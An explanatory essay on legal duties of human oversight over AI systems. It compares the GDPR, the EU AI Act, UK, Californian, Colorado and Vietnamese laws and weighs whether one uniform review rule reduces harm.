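# Requiring human oversight in every use of AI: whether one rule fits, and whether it reduces harm

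## What a human-oversight requirement asks for

A human-oversight requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a person can monitor, review, override or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The European Union imposes such duties in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and its AI Act of 2024. Supporters expect them to prevent harm and keep somebody answerable for the result. People disagree over whether one such duty can suit uses as different as spam filtering, hiring, medical imaging, driving and software agents (programs that carry out a chain of actions for a user). They also disagree over whether human overseers reduce harm.

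The phrase covers several quite different arrangements. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a city council uses software to assess claims for housing benefit. A woman who lost her job last month applies. The software looks up her income in the tax records, finds last year's salary, gives the claim a low score and drafts a refusal. An official signs the letter. A legislator who wants a human involved in that refusal could demand any of four things:

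- A person makes the decision. The official reads the claim, treats the score as one piece of evidence and reaches a conclusion.
- A person approves the decision. The software reaches the conclusion, and the letter goes out only once the official has signed it.
- A person can stop the system. Letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches, with the power to hold one back or switch the software off.
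- A person reconsiders the decision on appeal. Nobody looks at the claim until the woman objects, and then an official examines it afresh.

An official who makes the decision herself has to open the claim, where she would probably see that the woman is out of work. If she only approves a machine's decision, she starts from a finished refusal and needs a reason to depart from it, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking (automation bias). The paperwork looks the same in both cases because each ends in a signature.

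An appeal lets the claimant point out the mistake herself. But it comes late, perhaps after her rent has gone unpaid, and it depends on her knowing that there is something to contest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people are not always aware that an automated system has assessed them. People are also unlikely to appeal against a payment that is too generous, so appeals leave most overpayments uncorrected.

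### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on the subject describes the person's role by where they are relative to a "loop". The word comes from control engineering, where a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, a motor or valve acts, and the sensor measures again. An autopilot holding an aircraft at a set height works this way. Writers on AI now use "loop" for almost any automated process.

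A human in the loop, such as the official who signs the refusals, must approve each decision before it takes effect. She can catch a mistake in a single case if the file contains evidence of it, such as a salary figure from last year beside a statement that the claimant is unemployed, but not if the software shows her only a score. She will also struggle to see patterns, because she handles claims one at a time. The software might refuse nearly everyone who has recently lost a job, and she could sign the refusals for months without realising it.

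With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A supervisor with a screen of daily totals would notice if refusals doubled overnight, and could halt the letters. The woman's refusal would not stand out, because it is one plausible letter among hundreds. A council can withdraw a letter after sending it, but a supervisor who notices a physical accident a second late can no longer prevent it.

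A human over the loop decides whether to use the system, for which cases and under what rules. A council committee that compared a year of refusals with the results of appeals could discover the out-of-date tax records and have them replaced, or stop using the software, but this would come too late to help a refused applicant pay this month's rent.

These definitions are not standard. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), applied the terms to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, an operator can override the robot. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The European Commission, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defined a human in the loop as one who intervenes in every decision cycle, and added that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".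 Its human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and then monitors its operation. The Commission assigned ensuring that somebody can override a decision to a third category, "human-in-command", its name for the position over the loop. Two suppliers could therefore both promise a human on the loop but mean different powers.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, tried to replace the prepositions with a test from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They model the system as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a person. A pause counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt the program does not count. This yields three arrangements:

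- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, it comes at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction there are several real queries, possibly without any limit fixed in advance, and the work passes back and forth.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can accept or reject a single proposed route is doing trivial monitoring. A driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, and one who works with the planner from the choice of destination onwards has an involved interaction.

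Under this test, the official at the benefits office is a trivial monitor if she can only sign or decline to sign, even though she approves every decision and is in the loop by the usual definition. If she can write a different decision, her role becomes an endpoint action. A law that requires "approval" therefore leaves much undecided unless it also specifies what happens when the reviewer (the person assigned to check the output) refuses.

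Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because it makes more problems solvable with the same human. They deduce this from their model without assuming that the human answers correctly, and they have not measured it in a workplace. They also acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out some human limits. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> routes, about a million, but no driver could use the list.

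### Single decisions and whole systems

Reviewing a decision requires different information from controlling a system. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 3 in every 100 claims from people in steady work and 12 in every 100 from people who have just changed or lost jobs. An official who handles ten claims a day, half from each group, will see fewer than one wrong refusal a day on average. Even if she corrects every one, she may never suspect that the error rate differs between the groups. An auditor who re-examines 1,000 claims from each group will find about 30 wrong refusals in the first and 120 in the second, which makes the difference obvious.

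Institutional oversight is the control that an organisation or public body exercises over the whole system. It includes testing before use, limits on where the system may operate, and audits afterwards. The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight of running systems, which it considers the most consequential kind because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. It also recommends audits, and public evaluation and approval before deployment, reasoning that people reviewing individual cases cannot fix a system with inherent flaws.

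When there are too many decisions to review, the EDPS allows people to check a representative sample instead. It acknowledges that this check comes after the decisions have taken effect, and that a person whose case falls outside the sample may get no correction.

The European Commission said in 2019 that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Treating these controls as partial substitutes for oversight seems right if the aim is to reduce the number of errors, but it works less well if the aim is to give each claimant a hearing, since no amount of testing does that.

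Legislators also have to decide who has the duty to ensure oversight. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, can build in a stop button and a readable display, but only the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can appoint reviewers and give them enough time.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

A person can occupy any of these positions and still make no difference. Lawyers and regulators try to prevent this by requiring oversight to be "meaningful" and "effective", often without defining either word. The EDPS defined both in September 2025. Under its definitions, oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved and improves the quality of the decisions, rather than taking part as a formality or a symbolic gesture. It is effective when that involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm, promoting fairness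 or making decisions more reliable.

The definitions overlap because both include better decisions. They are most useful if "meaningful" refers mainly to what the reviewer does and "effective" to what changes as a result.

Poland's public employment services are an example of failure on the first count. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the category with their own decision. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Token review is review that formally exists but does not affect outcomes. Human Rights Watch made a similar distinction for weapons in 2012, when it classed some robots with a human on the loop as fully autonomous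 because the supervision was so limited.

Active review can still fail to reduce errors. Suppose a council's benefits software decides 100 claims and gets 10 wrong. An official studies every file and overturns 10 decisions, five of which were wrong and five right. The council still ends up with 10 wrong decisions, because she missed five errors and introduced five more. An inspector who looked only at how she worked would see time, attention, authority and a willingness to disagree. To find out that she hadn't reduced the number of errors, the inspector would need to know the correct answer in each case and compare the results with and without her. This is much harder to check. If a law requires effective oversight but doesn't provide for such a comparison, the evidence it produces in practice will show only that officials reviewed the decisions.

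### Where the idea came from

Present law draws on two traditions, and the older vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to work by Thomas Sheridan and others on supervisory control, in which a person monitors and reprograms a machine that runs its own cycle of sensing and acting. As cockpits became automated, aviation researchers asked how much a pilot must know and consent to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in industrial process control in 1983. She pointed out that a plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must then check that it is doing the job properly. Weapons policy added the question of who authorises the use of force, and the terms are still used there. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains "in the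 loop", "on the loop" and "off the loop", where people are absent, for a US defence readership. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies another origin in machine learning, where the human in the loop supplies feedback that trains the model.

The other tradition is data-protection law, which did not originally use the term "loop". The French parliament adopted the final text of its data law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), six years before Bainbridge's paper. Article 2 sets a stricter rule for courts than for other decision-makers. No court decision that involves judging a person's behaviour may be based on an automated profile of that person, while administrative and private decisions of the same kind may use a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gives people a right to contest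 the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, reads this as a right to a human in the loop, though one that its exceptions greatly weakened. The GDPR kept the right, and by 2019 the European Commission was citing it in the same paragraph as the engineers' terms. The AI Act followed five years later.

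Wilson and colleagues point out that most decision systems lack the return path that a control loop has. The autopilot measures the height again after it acts. After the benefits software sends a refusal letter, nobody at the council learns whether the refusal was right unless the council arranges an appeal or an audit.

### Horizontal rules and the two senses of "uniform"

Horizontal regulation covers AI across sectors, while sectoral regulation covers one field, such as medical devices or aviation, including any AI used in it. In 2019 the Commission endorsed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "human agency and oversight", which it meant to apply horizontally, to all AI systems in all industries. The requirements were non-binding, but the Commission noted that many existing provisions of EU law, often specific to a use or domain, already reflected one or more of them.

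A horizontal rule can still vary in strength. The Commission gave the example that software that suggests an unsuitable book is far less dangerous than software that misdiagnoses a cancer, and could be supervised less strictly. A uniform requirement goes further and imposes the same oversight duty on every use. People use the term "uniform requirement" in two senses.

In the wide sense, the duty applies to every AI system, which is easy to criticize. If a person had to approve each decision of a spam filter, somebody would have to read all the suspected spam, and the filter would have little point.

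In the narrow sense, the duty applies to every system in one broad legal class, such as the "high-risk" systems of the AI Act. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act requires, among other things, that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and disregard or reverse them. An ordinary spam filter is outside the class, so the objection about spam doesn't apply. But the systems inside the class may still differ too much for one rule. A recruiter can take a day over a shortlist of candidates, while an engineer supervising software that balances an electricity grid may have seconds to respond.

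Whether one rule can fit every use depends largely on its wording. A duty to make sure that a suitable person can step in could cover both the recruiter and the engineer, but it gives a deployer little idea of what to build. A duty to have a person approve each decision is definite but suits far fewer uses. The EDPS holds that there is "no one-size-fits-all model for human oversight" and that the mechanism should depend on the context, the task and the risks. This rules out a single mechanism but leaves room for a single general duty, provided that somebody works out what the duty means for each use.

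## How far existing laws treat all AI systems alike

The EU, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have all passed laws that require human involvement in some uses of AI, but none requires it in every use. Depending on the law, the duty to involve a person applies only when no human took part in the decision, when someone relied heavily on the software's output, when the output influenced the result, or when the system belongs to a class that legislators consider high-risk. Vietnam comes closest to a rule for all AI, but its concrete oversight duties apply mainly to high-risk systems.

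### What legislators usually restrict

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that set rules or give guidance on how people should oversee algorithms in government. They comprised 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk-scoring tools. Some of those tools estimate whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Another helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green sorted the documents by their central principle:

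- Twenty restrict decisions that an organisation makes "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen stress human discretion, so that a person remains free to depart from the algorithm.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, to rule out review that is only a formality.

All twenty documents in Green's collection that restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those made with no human involved, are proposed or passed laws. Only three laws in the collection take either of the other two approaches to human oversight.

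The ten risk-tool documents all stress discretion, but this is weak evidence that the law demands oversight. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS score that some US judges see before sentencing, wrote that staff "should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate. This lets staff disagree with the score but doesn't require them to check it. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep discretion over how to use them.

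Green found his documents by searching for recent legislation and by following academic and press coverage, so his proportions may not hold for all the world's laws. He finished before the EU adopted the AI Act, but he included the Commission's proposal for it among the documents that call for meaningful input.

### Decisions with no human in them

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known law of the "solely" kind, and Green found that many countries outside the EU had proposed or passed similar ones. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* sets out three exceptions, in the wording that Britain used until this year. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it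 and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Both conditions exclude many uses of AI. A spam filter that hides a newsletter has no legal or similarly significant effect, and software that balances an electricity grid makes no decisions about individuals. If a council's benefits software refuses a claim and an official signs the letter, Article 22 does not cover the refusal, provided that the official's part counts as involvement in law. Courts and regulators have developed tests for that, to catch token review. If it does count, the claimant may have to rely on whatever appeal the benefits system offers, whereas a fully automated refusal would have let her invoke Article 22, perhaps to have a person look at her claim.

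Green points out that restricting solely automated decisions leaves many of the most disputed government uses untouched, such as those in criminal justice and child welfare, where a person typically makes the final decision already. The restrictions also differ in strength. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa forbid solely automated decisions by default, as the GDPR does, while Brazil and Uganda allow them and give the people affected some protections. Twelve of the documents explicitly include a right to ask for human intervention after a decision.

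Britain has recently relaxed its restrictions on decisions made without human involvement. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions. An organisation can now usually make a significant decision without human involvement, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin.

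A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve a person afterwards only if the applicant asks. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token human check does not exempt a decision, but it does not define "meaningful". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the decision-maker has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister may also issue regulations specifying whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

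The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists the three regulations it amends, and the GDPR is not one of them. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR separately, so the adoption of the AI Omnibus left those changes undecided.

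### Published text

In one part of the AI Act, human review can exempt organisations from another duty. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that this duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, so this provision is already in force.

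Suppose a local news site uses a language model to write up a council's budget meeting. The site can publish the article without review if it adds a label. It can leave the label off if an editor reads the article and the publisher takes responsibility for it.

Article 50(4) sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be, so it is tempting to have an editor glance at the text and drop the label. The second condition partly offsets this, because a publisher who accepts editorial responsibility has a reason to care whether the article is accurate. The strength of that reason depends on the liability that comes with editorial responsibility, which varies between countries.

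### Reliance and influence

Two American states have chosen triggers that still apply when a person is present. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), contains two thresholds:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on a system's output for such a decision must direct a person to corroborate it. If the person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

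A person must corroborate the output before it can support a dismissal, which puts a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. However, the review duty covers very few decisions. It does not apply to hiring, promotion or shift scheduling, and the definition of an automated system explicitly excludes spam filters, firewalls and calculators.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it or with other material, such as personnel files, samples of work or interviews with witnesses. For example, warehouse software might recommend dismissing a worker for long idle periods when her scanner kept losing its charge. A manager who checks the scanner log will find the idle periods and confirm the recommendation, while one who talks to a colleague on the same shift may hear about the scanner. Both checks appear to satisfy the law, but only the second could reveal the mistake.

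The law does not define "primarily". But under the GovBuddy text, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which seems small for a large employer, although a court can also award punitive damages.

Colorado's legislators chose a lower threshold and a weaker duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which will never take effect. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Material influence has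 two parts. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. (The attorney general may add presumptions by rule.)

The law still applies when an official reads a score before signing a refusal letter, because the score can materially influence her decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, her involvement might take the refusal out of scope. But the person affected gets human review only after an adverse outcome, on request, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reviewing each of them on request is not commercially reasonable, and the law gives no figure to settle the argument.

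In 2022 Green complained that none of the seven documents calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it. The Colorado General Assembly has now written a definition. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, be trained for the task, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced it. This definition is close to the three elements Green had pieced together from vaguer documents: freedom to disagree, understanding of the algorithm and attention to all the relevant information. Every condition concerns the reviewer or the procedure, so a deployer could meet them all even if its reviewers made the decisions worse.

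Colorado's law excludes spam and robocall filters, antivirus software, spell-checkers, and tools for content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. Health care is one of the fields the law covers, but most providers and insurers subject to the federal health-privacy law are exempt except when they make employment decisions. A separate disclosure rule applies to their decisions about financial assistance to patients.

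The same use can therefore fall under one of these laws but not another. The table shows whether each law, along with Article 14 of the AI Act, would require some human role in each of five invented uses. It does not consider where the user is based.

| Use | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A–22D | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | No | No, excluded by name | No, excluded by name | No |
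| Software rejects job applicants and nobody looks | Yes, unless an exception applies | On request | No, hiring is outside | On request, if commercially reasonable | Yes |
| Software ranks applicants and a recruiter chooses | No, if the recruiter's part counts in law | No, if the recruiter's part is meaningful | No, hiring is outside | On request, if the ranking affected the outcome | Yes |
| A manager dismisses a worker, relying primarily on a score | No, if the manager's part counts in law | No, if the manager's part is meaningful | Yes, before the dismissal | On request, if commercially reasonable | Yes |
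| A medical device marks possible tumours for a doctor | No, if the doctor makes the diagnosis | No, if the doctor's part is meaningful | No | No, if the federal regulator oversees the device | Usually |

A "yes" in the last column indicates a weaker requirement than it may seem to, because Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system and leaves open what they do with each decision.

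### A principle for all AI in Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, contains the broadest wording. One of the fundamental principles in Article 4 is to maintain "human oversight and the capacity of human intervention over all decisions and actions" of AI systems, according to the translation published by the government's news service, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another translation, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses the phrase "human control and intervention capabilities regarding all decisions and behaviors". The news site VietNamNet wrote that humans must oversee "key decisions", which is narrower than either translation.

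Taken alone, the principle is a uniform requirement in the wide sense because it has no risk threshold, although the law as a whole excludes AI used only for defence, security and ciphers. The requirement is modest, though, because people must be able to intervene but need not approve what the system does. An email user who can open the junk folder, restore a message and switch off the filter arguably has that ability already.

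The detailed duties depend on a system's risk class. Under the VGP translation, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and intervene, and deployers must ensure that people can still intervene during use. The article on medium-risk and low-risk systems has rules on transparency and on answering to the authorities, but no such oversight duty. Under a separate article on public administration, AI may not replace the authority of the officials legally responsible for a decision, and those officials must review the results they use. The law also forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the oversight mechanisms it provides for.

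IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the law's risk-based structure similar to that of the EU's AI Act. That seems right, so even the law that comes closest to a universal mandate works mostly through its rules for high-risk systems. The government still has to issue detailed rules, which could strengthen the general principle.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

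The AI Act imposes its main human-oversight requirement only on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services, or if it is inside a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of the requirement as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus.

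The first paragraph requires developers to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so a second AI system that monitors the first would not be enough.

The second paragraph of Article 14 sets the aim of human oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and gives special weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore one safeguard among several. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether a particular oversight arrangement achieves that aim.

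The third paragraph makes the rule flexible. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, before the system goes on sale, the provider works out what oversight it needs.

The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the provider must give to the people who do the overseeing, "as appropriate and proportionate":

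- They can understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
- They can remain aware of automation bias.
- They can interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available.
- They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

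None of these abilities involves approving each decision before it takes effect. Suppose a bank uses high-risk software to assess loan applications and issue refusals automatically. If a trained supervisor understands the system, watches its results, can reverse a refusal and can switch the software off, the bank can reasonably argue that the arrangement satisfies the fourth paragraph. (The GDPR might still give the applicant a right to human intervention.) It is therefore an overstatement to say that the AI Act requires a human in the loop, since a human on the loop could be enough for most high-risk systems.

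On automation bias, the Act also requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, which a provider could try to achieve with a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen. The Act leaves open the empirical question of whether awareness makes people check more carefully.

The fifth paragraph is much stricter and applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a camera feed with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires human approval before action or sets a number of reviewers.

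The Act's two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national legislators have judged it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and a mistaken match by the police can lead to an arrest. If many member states use the exemption, the Act's strictest form of oversight will often not apply where a false match can do the most damage.

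### Who must do the overseeing, and from when

Article 14 mostly concerns what the provider supplies, while Article 26 covers the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are relevant to the poor training and discouraging managers in Poland's employment offices.

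Workload was also part of the Polish problem, and Article 26 is vaguer about it. "Support" might include enough time, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. Its next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A regulator who thought a reviewer with 400 cases a day lacked the necessary support would have to base that argument on the article's general wording.

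None of these requirements binds anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many high-risk obligations days before they were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under section A of Annex I. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III uses, so employers and public authorities gained sixteen months. As of December 2026, there are therefore no data on how Article 14 works in practice, and evidence about whether its approach reduces harm has to come from experiments and other settings.

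### Hiring, border control and medical devices under one text

Article 14 is proportionate as worded, since "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for providers to adapt. But the same text covers activities that have little in common. Three hypothetical systems show how much adapting providers would have to do.

The first system ranks applicants for an office job. A recruiter has days to look at the list and can put a rejected candidate back on it at any time before the job is filled. Stopping the software is harmless because the recruiter can deal with the applications later. Mistakes are hard to notice, however, because the recruiter never finds out how the people she turned down would have performed.

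The second helps a border officer decide which travellers to question. The officer has perhaps a minute for each traveller because others are waiting, but can ask questions or request another document. A wrong flag delays an innocent person and may humiliate them. If the system wrongly clears somebody, the officer will probably never find out. If the software is stopped, officers have to check travellers manually, which is safe but slow.

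The third is an insulin pump that uses AI to adjust a patient's dose overnight. Nobody watches it while the patient sleeps, so the ability to override its output is of little use unless an alarm wakes somebody. The pump also cannot just switch off, because a patient who gets no insulin for hours may become seriously ill. A "safe state" would probably mean reverting to a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance, and the designers have to define that state before they can build the stop button.

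All three systems could comply with Article 14 through quite different measures, so the AI Act doesn't force the same human check on hiring software and medical devices. But it gives little guidance on how to adapt oversight to each use. It requires oversight to be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, but provides no scale for any of them and no example of a sufficient measure for a given use. It doesn't set a reaction time or specify what share of a system's errors a reviewer should catch. Canada's federal directive, by comparison, sets specific human-involvement rules for decisions with a high or very high impact.

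This leaves the first judgment to the provider, who knows the system best but also wants to sell it. A hiring-software company whose product requires a trained specialist to spend ten minutes on every candidate will lose customers to one whose product requires a weekly dashboard check. Both can describe their oversight as commensurate. Technical standards and regulators' guidance may narrow the range of acceptable answers before the new dates, and detailed standards for each use would make Article 14 more like a set of separate rules for each sector.

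Which systems Article 14 covers matters as much as its wording. Cars and aircraft fall under section B of Annex I, to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The EU left human oversight of them to the rules of each transport sector, and those rules determine when a driver must be ready to take the wheel. The AI Act has no separate class for software agents, so their treatment depends on how they are used. If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, the Act treats the agent as a high-risk system. If the company uses an agent to book freight and pay suppliers, Article 14 will normally not apply, even though a mistaken payment may be expensive and hard to reverse.

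## The argument for requiring a human everywhere, premise by premise

Article 14 leaves providers to work out how much oversight is enough. A legislator who distrusted their judgment could instead require a person to check the output of every AI system, whatever its use. The most common argument for such a rule is that it would reduce harm. It has five premises:

1. AI systems make harmful errors that a person could recognise.
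2. A person assigned to check a system will notice those errors.
3. That person will then act, and act rightly.
4. Such checking is feasible in every application.
5. The rule's side effects are smaller than its gains.

If all five premises are true, the rule reduces harm overall. The argument doesn't assume that people decide better than machines. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the software when working alone can still improve the results if she corrects some of its errors and leaves its correct outputs unchanged. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, contrasts evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport with the impulse to require a human by law. That evidence would refute the argument only if it also showed that people add nothing to the automated systems.

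Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that explains much of the argument's appeal. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody discovered the mistake until one person looked into it. The first two premises held in her case, but a single case doesn't show how often they hold.

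### What would refute each premise

The first premise is that a person with enough time could spot the AI's errors. Researchers could test it by giving experienced staff the same files that reviewers get, with a mixture of right and wrong outputs and no deadline. If the staff can't tell which outputs are wrong, reviewing more carefully won't help. A recruiter who checks rejected applications may be unable to tell from the files which rejections were wrong.

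The second premise, that reviewers notice errors, has to hold under ordinary working conditions, when they have a queue of cases and the system is usually right. An employer can test this by inserting known errors into the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. A low count would refute the premise even if the same people found every error when they had plenty of time.

The third premise can fail in two ways. A reviewer may notice a mistake and leave it uncorrected, as some advisers in Poland's employment offices may have done when their managers discouraged overrides. She may also replace a correct output with a wrong one. An evaluator who compares results with and without her has to weigh the harm her wrong overrides caused against the harm her correct ones prevented.

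Weaknesses in these three premises compound. Suppose a person could recognise 80% of a system's errors, notices 60% of those, and correctly changes 90% of the ones she notices. She fixes about 43% of all the errors, and that figure doesn't subtract the correct outputs she makes wrong.

The fourth premise is the easiest to refute because it covers every application. It fails if there is even one important use in which nobody has time to check, or in which decisions far outnumber the available reviewers. A defender can instead require only that a person be able to stop the system. This weaker duty is feasible in many more uses, but it makes the second and third premises harder to defend because the person no longer looks at each decision. A fair test of the argument has to assume the same kind of oversight in every premise.

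The best evidence on the fifth premise would come from comparing organisations that must follow the rule with similar ones that need not. The comparison would have to include salaries, delays and less obvious effects, such as reviewers being blamed for errors they could not have prevented. Some of these are hard to weigh against each other. If a council pays every housing claim two days late to catch a few wrong refusals, it can measure the delay and count the refusals, but it can't tell from the data which matters more.

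A uniform rule might still reduce total harm if the premises are false for a few minor uses. But a rule that exempted those uses might reduce harm further, so a defender of the uniform rule also has to explain why exemptions would be a mistake.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human involved even if that didn't change the number of errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three arguments that link human oversight to fairness: it can correct errors and bias, it keeps somebody morally responsible, and it brings empathy into decisions. Only the first is mainly about accuracy. Lawyers add that oversight gives the people affected a chance to be heard, and many writers appeal to dignity.

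The appeal to dignity is that nobody should treat a person as an object to process. Huq traces one version to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means to an end. He notes that the German Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it struck down a provision allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances. But he points out that "dignity" has several meanings, citing a survey that found five in the opinions of the US Supreme Court alone.

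The chance to be heard has a firmer legal basis. According to the lecture slides *Contestability and Law*, New York City ended John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, and in 1970 the Supreme Court upheld the complaint he and others brought. *Challenging the Machine*, which covers government AI, defines contestability as the right to know why the government is making a decision and to have a chance to challenge it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process already requires this for many kinds of government decisions.

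Answerability means that an identifiable person must justify the decision and take the consequences if it is wrong. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis and is accountable for it. They argue that liability works by compensating victims and deterring carelessness, and that so far only humans can pay compensation or be deterred. This argument seems hasty, because a court can order a hospital to pay without finding a doctor who approved the diagnosis. A reviewer is more valuable as someone who can explain the decision, having reached it herself, than as someone to hold liable.

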